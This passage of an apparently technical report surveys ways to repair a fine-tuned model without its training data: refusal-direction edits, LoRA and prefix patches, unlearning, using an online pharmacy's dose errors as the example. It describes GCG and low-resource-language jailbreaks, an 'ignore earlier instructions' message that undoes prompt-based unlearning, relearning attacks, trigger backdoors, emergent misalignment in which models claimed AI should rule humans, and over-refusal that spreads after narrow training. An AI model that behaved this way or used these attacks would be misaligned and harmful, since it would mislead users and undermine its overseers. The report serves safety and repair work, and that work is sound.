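RESTA matched the adapter overall. It improved safety less but was the only method that increased the number of harmless requests the models answered. An online pharmacy gets far more ordinary questions than harmful ones, so it might reasonably prefer RESTA. The adapter is easier to store and exchange, because RESTA's weight difference can be as large as the model. The comparison can't establish a general ranking, because it covers only very small models from one family and the adapter's developers ran it.

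### Testing the base's direction against an active attacker

Han and Takahashi used fixed prompts, so their results don't show what happens when someone keeps altering a request until the patched model complies. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), using a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is much closer to the pharmacy's model. They used an attack called GCG, which automatically searches for text that will make the model comply when added to a harmful request.

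The attack succeeded 31% of the time against the unedited fine-tuned model. Writing the base model's refusal direction into one layer lowered the rate to 4%, while writing the fine-tuned model's own direction into the same layer lowered it only to 25%. This is good evidence for taking the direction from the base model, though the result comes from one model.

The success rate of a simpler attack, which manipulates how the model picks its tokens, fell from 18.4% to 10.8% on prompts without the model's usual format but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% on prompts with it.

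The full method, SPECTRA, tries to limit the edit to inputs that resemble harmful requests. It records the outputs of W on harmful prompts and finds the few directions that account for most of them. A matrix Π keeps only the part of an output that lies along those directions, and the edit becomes

W' = W + αv(vᵀΠW)

where α sets the strength. An output with nothing along those directions stays exactly as it was. Chhabra and colleagues report that this improves refusal with a negligible change in false refusals. The algebra doesn't guarantee such a result, because harmless questions can share those directions. A frightened parent's question about an accidental overdose may use much the same words as a harmful request, and the pharmacy would need to test questions like that separately.

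### Choosing which parts of the model to edit

The Safety Direction Adapter applies the same λ in every layer. Steer2Edit, the method developed by Sun and colleagues, instead sets a separate strength for each neuron and each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention). If W now stands for the output weights of one such component and μ for its average input, the component's score is

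g = cos(v, Wμ)

A positive score means that the component usually pushes towards refusal, and a negative score means that it usually pushes away. The strength of the edit is then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − a, 0) / b

where a and b are settings that the researchers choose on a validation set. If |g| is below a, the component stays unchanged. Otherwise the edit has the same form as the adapter's, v times vᵀW, apart from scaling. It strengthens components that favour refusal and weakens those that oppose it. For safety, the edits fell mostly on a small number of attention heads.

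Sun and colleagues compared this with steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They measured the model's refusal rate on harmful requests under two automated attacks, and on about 1,000 harmless prompts. Safety-trained models often refuse the prompts in this harmless set, which explains why the refusal rate on them started high.

| Version | Refused harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
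| Unedited | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steering, medium strength | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Steering, highest strength | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

Steer2Edit was safer than the strongest steering and over-refused less. Compared with medium steering, which over-refused at a similar rate, it refused about 28 percentage points more of the harmful requests.

However, the table does not show the edited model's loss of general ability. Its average score on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. On the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the safety score rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but the ability score fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, including a drop in school mathematics from 48.3% to 26.9%. A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained just as clearly in safety and lost only 0.6 points of ability. The loss of ability varies too much between models for an operator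 to assume it will be small.

Steer2Edit suits an operator who hasn't found the base model, because it computes the direction v from the faulty model's own answers. It sorts the answers into refusals and non-refusals and compares the model's internal activity between the two groups. This works only if the model still refuses sometimes. Chhabra and colleagues' test of a medical fine-tune also suggests that a direction computed from a fine-tune can be less effective than one computed from its base model.

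### Rescaling the weights behind a bad instruction

Some faults appear only when someone prompts the model for them. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (October 2026), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues tried to make models ignore instructions to lie or to give sexist answers. Their method doesn't use a direction.

For the sexism edit, they wrote 25 questions about gender and paired each with an instruction to answer in a sexist way and an instruction to answer fairly. They ran both versions through the model and measured how active each input to each weight matrix was. If n_j is the average activity of input j, its contrast is

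c_j = u · n_j(sexist) − (1 − u) · n_j(fair)

where u sets the balance between the two conditions. They multiply each weight's size by the contrast of its input, select the top 4% of weights in every matrix and shrink them, set them to zero or reverse their sign. A short validation test determines how far to go.

The researchers tested the edit on five models with 116 new prompts. The unedited models gave sexist answers 57.9% of the time on average. The edit reduced this to 24.3%, a system prompt asking for fair answers reduced it to 30.2%, and the two together reduced it to 11.9%.

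Combining the edit with the prompt works well because they fail on different questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave 38 sexist answers with the edit alone and 44 with the prompt alone, but only 19 questions got a sexist answer in both cases. With the edit and prompt together, it gave six sexist answers. The edit's advantage over the prompt is less certain, as it was clear on only one of the five models. In a small preliminary check, human raters found sexist content in 38% of answers after the edit, 48% with the prompt and 53% with neither. They did not judge the combination.

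The sexism edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, by 0.5 to 5.4 points. It also made some models worse at following harmless style instructions, such as answering like a pirate. The share of these that Llama followed fell from 95.8% to 79.2%, and Qwen2.5-3B's share fell from 87.5% to 66.7%. The test had only 24 such instructions, so each failure changes the score by about four points.

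The separate edit against lying had a similar side effect on fiction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues asked the edited models for false statements with a legitimate purpose, such as a line for a character who believes something untrue. Compliance fell by 8 to 29 points on four of the five models. The models rarely refused outright and mostly corrected the false statement.

Both edits target obedience to a bad instruction, which limits their use for the pharmacy, whose model recommends adult doses for toddlers without being told to. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that their edit against lying had no effect on lies that models told because of an incentive rather than an instruction, so a similar edit might well not fix an unprompted fault.

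### A direction for caution about doses

A stronger refusal direction wouldn't solve the pharmacy's problem either, because a parent who asks about paracetamol is making a harmless request. If an adapter did affect such questions, the model might refuse outright, which could leave the parent to guess.

The engineers could try to estimate a direction for the behaviour they want. Sun and colleagues showed that Steer2Edit can change behaviours other than refusal. After the edit, Llama-3-8B preferred a true answer to a plausible false one 53.1% of the time, up from 40.3%, and its general ability fell by about three points. In another experiment, Steer2Edit shortened the reasoning that models wrote before answering.

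For the pharmacy, one set of examples would contain answers in which the model asks for missing details or refers the parent to a pharmacist. The other would contain answers that only state a dose. If the deployed model almost never gives the first kind of answer, the engineers could look for examples from its base model. They would need to keep medicines, ages and question lengths similar in both sets, so that v measures caution and not some other difference, such as that between children's and adults' medicines.

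None of these studies tested such an edit. It would probably also affect some questions that only look similar, so a customer who asks how many tablets come in the adult pack might get a question about a child's weight. Even if the edit worked, it could only change how often the model hands a question over. The direction contains no information about the right dose for a two-year-old, so a model has to learn correct doses from examples to give them itself.

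## Patching by fine-tuning

The pharmacy can teach its model the right doses by training it on examples that a pharmacist writes. A fine-tuning patch needs only the weights, a training program and a few thousand questions with good answers. But training on dose questions also changes the model's answers about refunds and parcels, and the engineers don't have the contractor's examples to prevent this.

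### The procedure

The engineers start by collecting failures. They search past conversations for dose questions and remove personal details. They then ask the model several hundred more questions in the words customers use, including some that misspell the medicine or leave out the patient's weight. A pharmacist writes the correct answer to each question. The engineers also keep the model's wrong answers, because preference training needs them.

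Next they add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, paired with ordinary helpful answers, so that the model learns when not to apply the new caution. The rest of the training set covers the model's normal work and replaces the lost original data. The old model can generate most of it.

They then train a LoRA adapter, trying a few learning rates and saving several checkpoints from each run. As with any repair, they decide beforehand how many negative flips they will accept, then use one set of held-out questions to choose the best checkpoint and another to score it.

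A first attempt might use these proportions, which are an illustration and not the result of an experiment:

| Part of the training set | Examples | Share | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses of 32 medicines for five age groups, each asked in five ways | 800 | 20% | Pharmacist |
| Missing details, other medicines and emergencies | 200 | 5% | Pharmacist |
| Harmless lookalikes | 800 | 20% | Old model, checked by staff |
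| Orders, refunds and deliveries | 1,800 | 45% | Old model |
| General instructions | 400 | 10% | Old model |

The pharmacist has to write 160 dose answers and 200 others, which takes about 60 hours at ten minutes each. For testing, the engineers hold back additional wordings of the dose questions and leave eight medicines out of training. The model can't work out a dose it wasn't trained on, so for those eight it should refer the parent to a pharmacist, and any confident number counts as a failure.

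Some published recipes use a larger share of repair examples. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) matched each batch of refusals with a batch of ordinary tasks. The pharmacy could try repair shares of 10%, 25% and 50% and compare the resulting models on the questions set aside for choosing a version.

### What each part of the loss protects

The training program lowers a sum of three terms:

L = L_repair + α · L_rehearsal + β · D

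L_repair is the average of −log p_new(y|x) over the pharmacist's answers, and L_rehearsal is the same average over the lookalikes and ordinary tasks. D measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the old model's on those ordinary tasks. At each position in the text it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_t p_old(t) · log(p_old(t) / p_new(t))

where the sum covers every token t that could come next. Suppose that partway through a refund answer the old model gives "five" an 80% chance and "ten" a 20% chance. If the new model gives them 75% and 25%, D is only 0.007. If it gives each 50%, D is 0.19. The penalty therefore tolerates small shifts and resists large ones.

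If the repair term is too weak, the model keeps recommending adult doses, but weak rehearsal can do much wider damage. When Li and colleagues trained their adapter on refusals alone, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.3% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. The model could no longer write normal answers and kept repeating certain tokens.

The divergence penalty covers changes that rehearsal can miss, because D compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, while L_rehearsal depends only on the probability of the token in the reference answer. If β is too small, the model's tone or format can drift even though it still answers the rehearsed questions correctly. With an adapter, the penalty needs no second copy of the model, because the program can detach the adapter to compute p_old.

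D should not cover the dose questions themselves. Suppose the old model gives the right dose with probability q and one particular wrong dose otherwise. If the engineers apply both the repair loss and the penalty to that question, the sum is lowest when the new model gives the right dose with probability

p = (1 + βq) / (1 + β)

For q = 0.1, this is 92% when β is 0.1 but only 55% when β is 1. At the higher value, a penalty meant as a safeguard would leave almost half of these parents with the wrong dose.

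Many training programs shuffle all the examples together and take a single average, so the proportions in the data replace α. The pharmacy's mixture has three ordinary examples for each repair example, which is roughly equivalent to setting α to 3 if the answers are similar in length.

### How one repair wears away another

Fine-tuning a model to fix a new fault can undo the repair of an old one. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a small patch to stop Llama-2-7B from producing toxic text. They tested it on 120 prompts that tend to draw out insults and obscenities, generating 25 answers to each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic answer fell from 100% to 43%. It rose to 58% after they trained the same patch to reduce gender bias, and to 85% after they trained it further to refuse harmful requests.

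Rehearsal, which mixed the earlier toxicity examples into the bias training, didn't prevent this. The toxic share after the bias training was 58% with or without it. The share was even higher, at 93%, when the researchers trained a separate patch for each fault and attached all three, and it reached 99% when they averaged three independently trained patches.

As with repeated edits, it is probably safer to return to the original weights and train a single patch on all the repair examples, old and new. Arif and colleagues didn't test this, and the repairs might still interfere with each other, but none would overwrite the others by being trained last.

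### Refusals that spread and fixes that don't

Fine-tuning on a handful of examples can teach a model to refuse far more questions than it should. In an experiment described in *R1dacted* (2025), researchers added evasive answers about Taiwan to a set of reasoning problems and trained Qwen-7B-Instruct on the mixture. After 30 evasive examples, the model evaded 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. After ten, it evaded 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence. The model also evaded questions on other political subjects. Its mathematics and science scores hardly changed, so an operator who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

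The pharmacy's repair carries a similar risk if hundreds of answers end with the same advice to ask a pharmacist. The pharmacist should vary the wording, and the training set should include similar questions that mention the same medicines but need no referral.

The opposite failure is a behaviour that appears only for the kind of request used in training. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, evades many direct questions about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But when researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they found no evasion. A patch for dose questions could have the same gap. A parent might paste in the leaflet for an adult medicine and ask for a short version for a two-year-old, which looks more like a summarising task than a dose question.

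Results for other languages vary. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. An attacker who could try several of these languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English. But *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes across Languages* (2024) reports that English-only training cut one multilingual model's toxic continuations from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Neither study covered doses, so the pharmacy's tests, at least, need dose questions in every language its customers use.

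### When narrow training changes the whole model

Training a model on one subject sometimes changes its behavior on unrelated ones. When narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly harmful or deceptive, researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, a term Betley, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the answers didn't mention. On a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause the harm.

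Bad medical advice has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models on it and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. If the contractor's data contained many unsafe dose answers, the pharmacy's model may have faults that nobody has thought to look for. The engineers should ask the old model some general questions about honesty and harm before assuming that doses are the only problem. They should also keep unchecked medical answers out of the substitute data, since these could cause the same problem.

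The effect seems easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. The pharmacy could easily do that. But the researchers had caused the misalignment themselves and knew which questions would reveal it. Betley and colleagues also made a model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger, and questions without the trigger wouldn't show whether further training had removed that behaviour.

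### A patch made of fifty invented tokens

Arif and colleagues' patch is a learned prefix. Llama-2-7B represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The prefix consists of 50 more such lists, which correspond to no real words and are placed before the user's text. Training adjusts only these 204,800 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's weight count. Removing the prefix restores the old model exactly.

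The researchers first trained the prefix to reproduce answers from a safer model. They then trained it on pairs consisting of a good answer g from the safer model and a bad answer b from the faulty one, using a method called direct preference optimisation:

L = −log σ(c · [log(p_new(g)/p_old(g)) − log(p_new(b)/p_old(b))])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and c sets the strength. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one. Training only to copy good answers left toxicity close to its original level, while training only on pairs reduced toxicity but damaged the writing.

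The method needs only text from the safer model, and that model can come from another family. When Arif and colleagues patched Llama 2 with answers from a safer Llama 3, the toxic share of its output was 5.0%, compared with 18.3% when they used answers from a safer Llama 2. The table shows some of their main results, and lower percentages are better.

| Fault and model | Unrepaired | Written safety instruction | Prefix | Safer model |
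|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic answer, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Prompts with a toxic answer, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Sentences with gendered words, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests answered, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The prefix clearly had a much larger effect than a written instruction, but the exact figures are less reliable than they look. The toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B scored 12.5% in this experiment and 43% in the one on successive repairs, although both appear to use 120 prompts with 25 answers each. The perfect scores on harmful requests are even harder to interpret, because the study did not test for over-refusal.

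The bias results suggest that some of the change is superficial. In Vicuna-13B, the prefix removed every gendered word from the test answers, but a measure of the model's underlying preference for "he" or "she" fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the safer model scored 0.14. In the published examples, patched answers about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting things begin with the same sentences about someone "very social and outgoing".

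The two Llama models lost little general knowledge, dropping 0.6 and 0.1 points on MMLU, but the multilingual model Aya-23-8B dropped 5.4 points. A LoRA adapter trained on the same data reduced average toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but it slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. Engineers can avoid most of that slowdown by merging the adapter into the model's weights.

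The pharmacy wouldn't need a safer model, because the pharmacist's answers could serve as the good half of each pair and the old model's recorded mistakes as the bad half. An adapter is probably the better choice for doses, since 50 invented tokens may be too few to store 160 doses. Arif and colleagues tested changes in manner, such as politeness and refusal, which need much less new information.

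### One patch for many fine-tunes

A firm may run several models that different contractors fine-tuned from the same base. TRACE, the method that Li and colleagues published in 2026, trains one adapter for the base and adds it unchanged to every fine-tune:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tune + φ

Here φ is the adapter and θ stands for a model's weights. The adapter has to work on models that didn't exist when it was trained. Li and colleagues therefore damage a copy of the base model on purpose, and train the adapter to restore refusals as the damage grows from light to heavy. In each round, they switch the adapter off and briefly train the copy on harmful answers and ordinary tasks. Then they freeze the copy, switch the adapter on and train it on refusals and ordinary tasks.

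An adapter restored safe behavior in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B after each was fine-tuned separately on three harmful datasets of 100 to 1,000 examples. The unrepaired models answered between 2% and 18% of harmful requests safely, and the adapter raised this to 100% in all six cases. When the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the repaired models answered at least 94% of harmful requests safely, and accuracy on the task changed by at most 1.7 points. Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.3 points.

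Training the adapter on increasingly damaged copies of the base model accounts for nearly all of this result. An adapter trained only on the undamaged base reached 16% safety on the fine-tuned models, and one trained only on the most damaged copy reached 9%. An operator shouldn't expect an ordinary patch for a base model to work on models fine-tuned from it.

The size of the improvement depends on the judge, however. For the PureBad dataset, the main safety classifier rated at most 10% of the unrepaired models' answers as safe. A second judge, which detected refusals, counted 58% refusals before the repair and 96% after it. Both judges showed a large improvement, but the second rated the unrepaired model as much safer than the first did.

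Li and colleagues leave over-refusal to future work, but it may be a concern because they trained the model to answer every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal. That kind of data spread most effectively in the Taiwan experiment.

TRACE would take more work than it saves for a single model. The pharmacy has the faulty weights and can fine-tune them directly, without simulating what the contractor did. If it had ten assistants built on one base model, its engineers could adapt the idea by damaging a copy of that model with bad dose answers and training the adapter on the pharmacist's corrections. Nobody seems to have tried this for a factual fault.

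### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues report in *Safety at One Shot* (2026) that training on one example can restore a model's refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmful answers, then trained them ten times on one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a polite refusal. This second round cut compliance with harmful requests from 95.5% to zero in Llama-3.1-8B, from 98.5% to 16.4% in Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral and Qwen rates were slightly lower than before the harmful training. The models kept the task skills the researchers measured, and the repair took a minute or two of computing on Llama-2-7B.

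They suggest that different refusal examples push the weights in much the same direction. In the four models they analysed, the strongest 20 components of the weight change from one example contained 86–95% of its total squared size. This would explain why more examples added little safety and began to reduce task accuracy. The choice of example still matters. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning on a general refusal left harmful compliance at or near zero, but fine-tuning on a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%.

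Li and colleagues reran the method and got much worse results. The single example brought Llama to 100% safety after the mildest harmful fine-tune, but only to 67% and 13% after the other two. It also cut accuracy on one database task from 81% to 19%. The two teams used different training data and test questions, and Li and colleagues were comparing the method with one of their own. But the size of the harmful dataset can't fully explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues reported full recovery even after 1,000 harmful examples.

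The method takes few enough resources that an operator can try it on a copy of the model before deciding which team to believe. It can only restore behavior the model already had, so it might help a fine-tuned model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests, but not the pharmacy's model.

### R1 1776, a model retuned by outsiders

In early 2025 the search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer the political questions it had evaded. DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training data, so Perplexity was in much the same position as an operator without records, though it had far more money. The resulting model, *R1 1776*, has 671 billion weights, nearly a hundred times as many as the pharmacy's model.

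Perplexity followed roughly the procedure above. Human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company built a classifier to detect questions about them in several languages. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, it then found matching questions from users who had given permission. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that this produced 40,000 prompts. Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts, and it has not disclosed exactly where the answers came from.

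Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects, and human annotators and AI judges checked the answers for evasion. The company also reported that the model matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats the case as evidence that R1's censorship was neither a separate layer that could be removed nor a permanent part of the model.

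Later tests confirmed that the evasion had gone but raised doubts about the accuracy of the answers. *R1dacted* tested R1 1776 on 10,030 questions that R1 had evaded and found no refusals. It also compared the model's answers to 600 of those questions with answers coaxed out of the original R1. One AI judge found the original more accurate in 58% of cases and another in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. AI judges can also get such details wrong, and the comparison favoured the paper's own method of getting answers. Still, Perplexity's published tests measured evasion on these subjects and reasoning elsewhere, so they could easily have missed a loss of accuracy on the repaired subjects. The pharmacy could make the same mistake by counting how often the old adult dose appears without checking whether the new dose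 is right.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a different problem in the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. They used a program that gets a model to list subjects it avoids and then tests each one. The model answered questions on all the political topics when its weights were stored at 16 bits each. When they compressed the weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, it refused questions on ten groups of topics, most of them sensitive in China. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model, but its paid service was running the compressed one. An engineer at the company confirmed the problem to the researchers, and Perplexity had fixed it by 8 April 2025.

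Rounding may explain why the refusals returned. Fine-tuning often changes a weight only slightly, say from 0.0501 to 0.0504. If the compressed format stores weights in steps of 0.001, both values become 0.050 and that part of the repair is lost. If the pharmacy plans to compress its model, it should do so before training the patch, keep the adapter at full precision, and run the final tests on the exact files it will deploy.

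## Removing dangerous knowledge, memorised data and hidden triggers

A pharmacist can check a repaired dose answer by reading it, but some faults are harder to check. The base model may contain knowledge that would help someone make a poison. The contractor may have trained the model on real customers' conversations, and somebody may have planted a hidden trigger in the training data. To confirm that any of these faults is fixed, the pharmacy has to show that something is absent from the model, and it has no record of the training data.

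### What exact unlearning would require

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call unlearning exact when the owner discards the model, deletes the unwanted data and trains a new model on the rest. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a looser standard, certified unlearning, which requires the result to be almost indistinguishable from a retrained model. For every set S of possible models,

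P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

The pharmacy can't meet either standard. It has no data to retrain on, and most certified algorithms need the loss to be convex, with a single valley, which a language model's loss is not.

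Nobody could confirm the removal by inspecting the weights, either. Each training step averages the changes that a small batch of examples calls for, so different batches can produce the same step. Two examples that would move a weight by 3 and 5 units have the same average effect as two that would move it by 2 and 6. Thudi and colleagues show that training with or without the disputed data can therefore lead to the same weights. They conclude that an auditor can only check the procedure. The owner needs evidence of that procedure, such as a log of checkpoints, batches and settings, and the pharmacy has lost those records.

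Removal is easier if the unwanted data came only from the contractor. The base model was never trained on it, so going back to the base model removes the data's influence completely. The pharmacy would then have to train the base model for customer service again. It couldn't safely use conversations written by the old model for this, because they might contain the details the pharmacy wants to remove.

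### Approximate methods and the data they need

Other repairs only approximate a retrained model, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that for language models there is usually no retrained model to compare them with. Most approximate methods need a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three common ones:

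| Method | Loss | Effect on the forget set | Effect on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −L_forget + L_retain | Makes the correct next token less probable | Ordinary training |
| Maximum entropy | L_uniform + L_retain | Pushes all tokens towards equal probability | Ordinary training |
| RMU (representation misdirection) | L_misdirect + L_preserve | Pushes the model's internal state in a random direction | Keeps the internal state close to the original |

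Gradient difference can go on damaging the model long after the forbidden answers have gone. Lowering a token's probability from 100% to 1% raises L_forget by 4.6, and lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raises it by another 4.6. Training therefore rewards both changes equally, though users would hardly notice the second. One variant reduces this problem by giving less weight to tokens that already have a low probability. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) explains that another method, negative preference optimisation, works like the preference training used for patches but uses only the bad answer from each pair.

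None of these methods needs the original training set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds a substitute retain set from general text, such as Wikipedia articles, and texts close to the forbidden subject. *SHRED* (2026) uses no retain set.

The forget set is harder to replace, because the operator may not know which texts the model learned the dangerous material from. Researchers face this problem even when they are given a forget set. Much of the research uses WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, which comes with texts to forget. *SHRED* searched those texts for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the security questions. Many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything it learned from such texts and still answer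 many of the questions.

### Damage to related subjects

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. The researchers started with the biology topics in WMDP, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from them and generated 352,961 questions. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Every method reduced accuracy most on subjects close to the target. With most methods accuracy recovered on more distant subjects, but gradient difference and one other method caused large losses at every distance. Earlier studies had scored the same models on MMLU and reported little harm.

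The methods also removed less knowledge than their scores suggested. Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Unlearning can harm legitimate knowledge while leaving some dangerous knowledge in place, and an operator needs new questions to detect either problem.

How much unlearning damages a model's other knowledge depends partly on how the model stores its knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on Wikipedia, varying how much of the network biology shared with other subjects. They then made each model forget biology to the same degree. With two of the three unlearning methods, damage to other subjects was about a quarter as large in the models that stored biology most separately as in the model that stored it least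 separately. With the third method, the difference was small.

An operator can't change how a finished model was trained, but can choose the retain set. Wybitul and colleagues left medicine, chemistry and earth science out of theirs, and performance fell more in these neighbouring subjects than in distant ones. If the pharmacy wants its model to forget how to make poisons, it should fill the retain set with questions about overdoses, antidotes and drug interactions, because the model might otherwise lose knowledge that could save a customer's life.

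Unlearning can also push accuracy on the unwanted data too low. In an image-classification experiment in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), a model retrained without the unwanted images still classified 38.4% of them correctly, because it could generalise from similar images. The paper's unlearning method reduced accuracy on the unwanted images to zero, but the resulting model's accuracy on related classes was 78.2%, compared with 83.9% for the retrained model.

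### Whether removed knowledge returns

Many unlearning methods hide knowledge without removing it. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, training the unlearned model a little further and measuring how much of its old score returns. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 training steps restored nearly all of a model's performance on the WMDP biology questions, and no method tested withstood this. A newer method, *BLADE* (2026), scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability in one test, against 0.828 for the best of seven rivals. Its results still worsened after the model was trained once through the forgotten material.

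Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that removed knowledge returns quickly because existing methods mostly alter the dominant components of the model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Their method targets minor components and resists relearning substantially better.

The pharmacy runs its model on its own servers, so outsiders can't retrain it to recover the removed knowledge. The pharmacy's own later repairs are more likely to bring it back, though the evidence conflicts on which kinds of training do this. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few samples related to the removed subject fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. *KUDA* (2026) cites earlier work in which the knowledge returned after fine-tuning on retain data (examples of what the model should still know),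 or after just storing the weights at lower precision. Retain sets often include neighbouring subjects, which might explain the difference. The engineers should repeat the forget tests after every patch and after compression.

Operators should also save the weight change that did the unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that adding the same change again after fine-tuning still lowered the biology score, even when the model had been fine-tuned on the forget set itself. This safeguard takes little effort for an operator who controls the weights, but it can't protect a model that other people can download.

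Removal that depends on an instruction is even weaker. *DUET* (2026) used a prompt to suppress answers about Harry Potter, which lowered the score on those questions from 40.0 to 4.5. A user message telling the model to ignore earlier instructions raised the score to 37.6. After *DUET* trained the suppression into the weights, the same message raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects the model's internal activity as it runs. This cut accuracy on the WMDP security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by less than a point. But the method leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge returns when someone runs the model without the redirection.

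### Copying the unlearned model into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues found a more durable method. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. To test an ideal case of removal, they trained it to copy the predictions of a second model that had never seen Korean, until the two agreed almost perfectly. The first model still relearned Korean much faster than the second learned it. But a new model, trained from random weights on the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the second model.

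Two models can give the same answers even if one contains far more hidden knowledge, so testing their answers can't reveal the difference. Distilling a model into fresh weights transfers its behaviour but leaves most of the hidden knowledge behind. Distillation also worked when the teacher had been through ordinary unlearning, though less well when that unlearning had been poor.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then trains the copy to match the undamaged one:

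θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α slows relearning but requires more training to recover the useful skills. At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, using 60–80% of the compute.

That is still too expensive for most operators. A lighter version on Gemma-2-2B, with α = 0.25, made hazardous knowledge slower to return but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Some other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The pharmacy would also need public text in place of the pretraining data that the small experiments used. If it already plans to copy its model into a smaller one, unlearning first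 would add little cost.

### Testing for memorised personal data

If the contractor trained the model on the pharmacy's old customer conversations, it may have memorised names, addresses or prescriptions. The pharmacy still has its customer records, so its engineers can give the model the start of an old message and check whether it continues with the right address. They can also put a customer's real phone number and 9,999 invented ones into the same sentence and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. If the model had never seen the real number and nothing in the sentence hinted at it, that number would rank as the most probable in about one in 10,000 tests.

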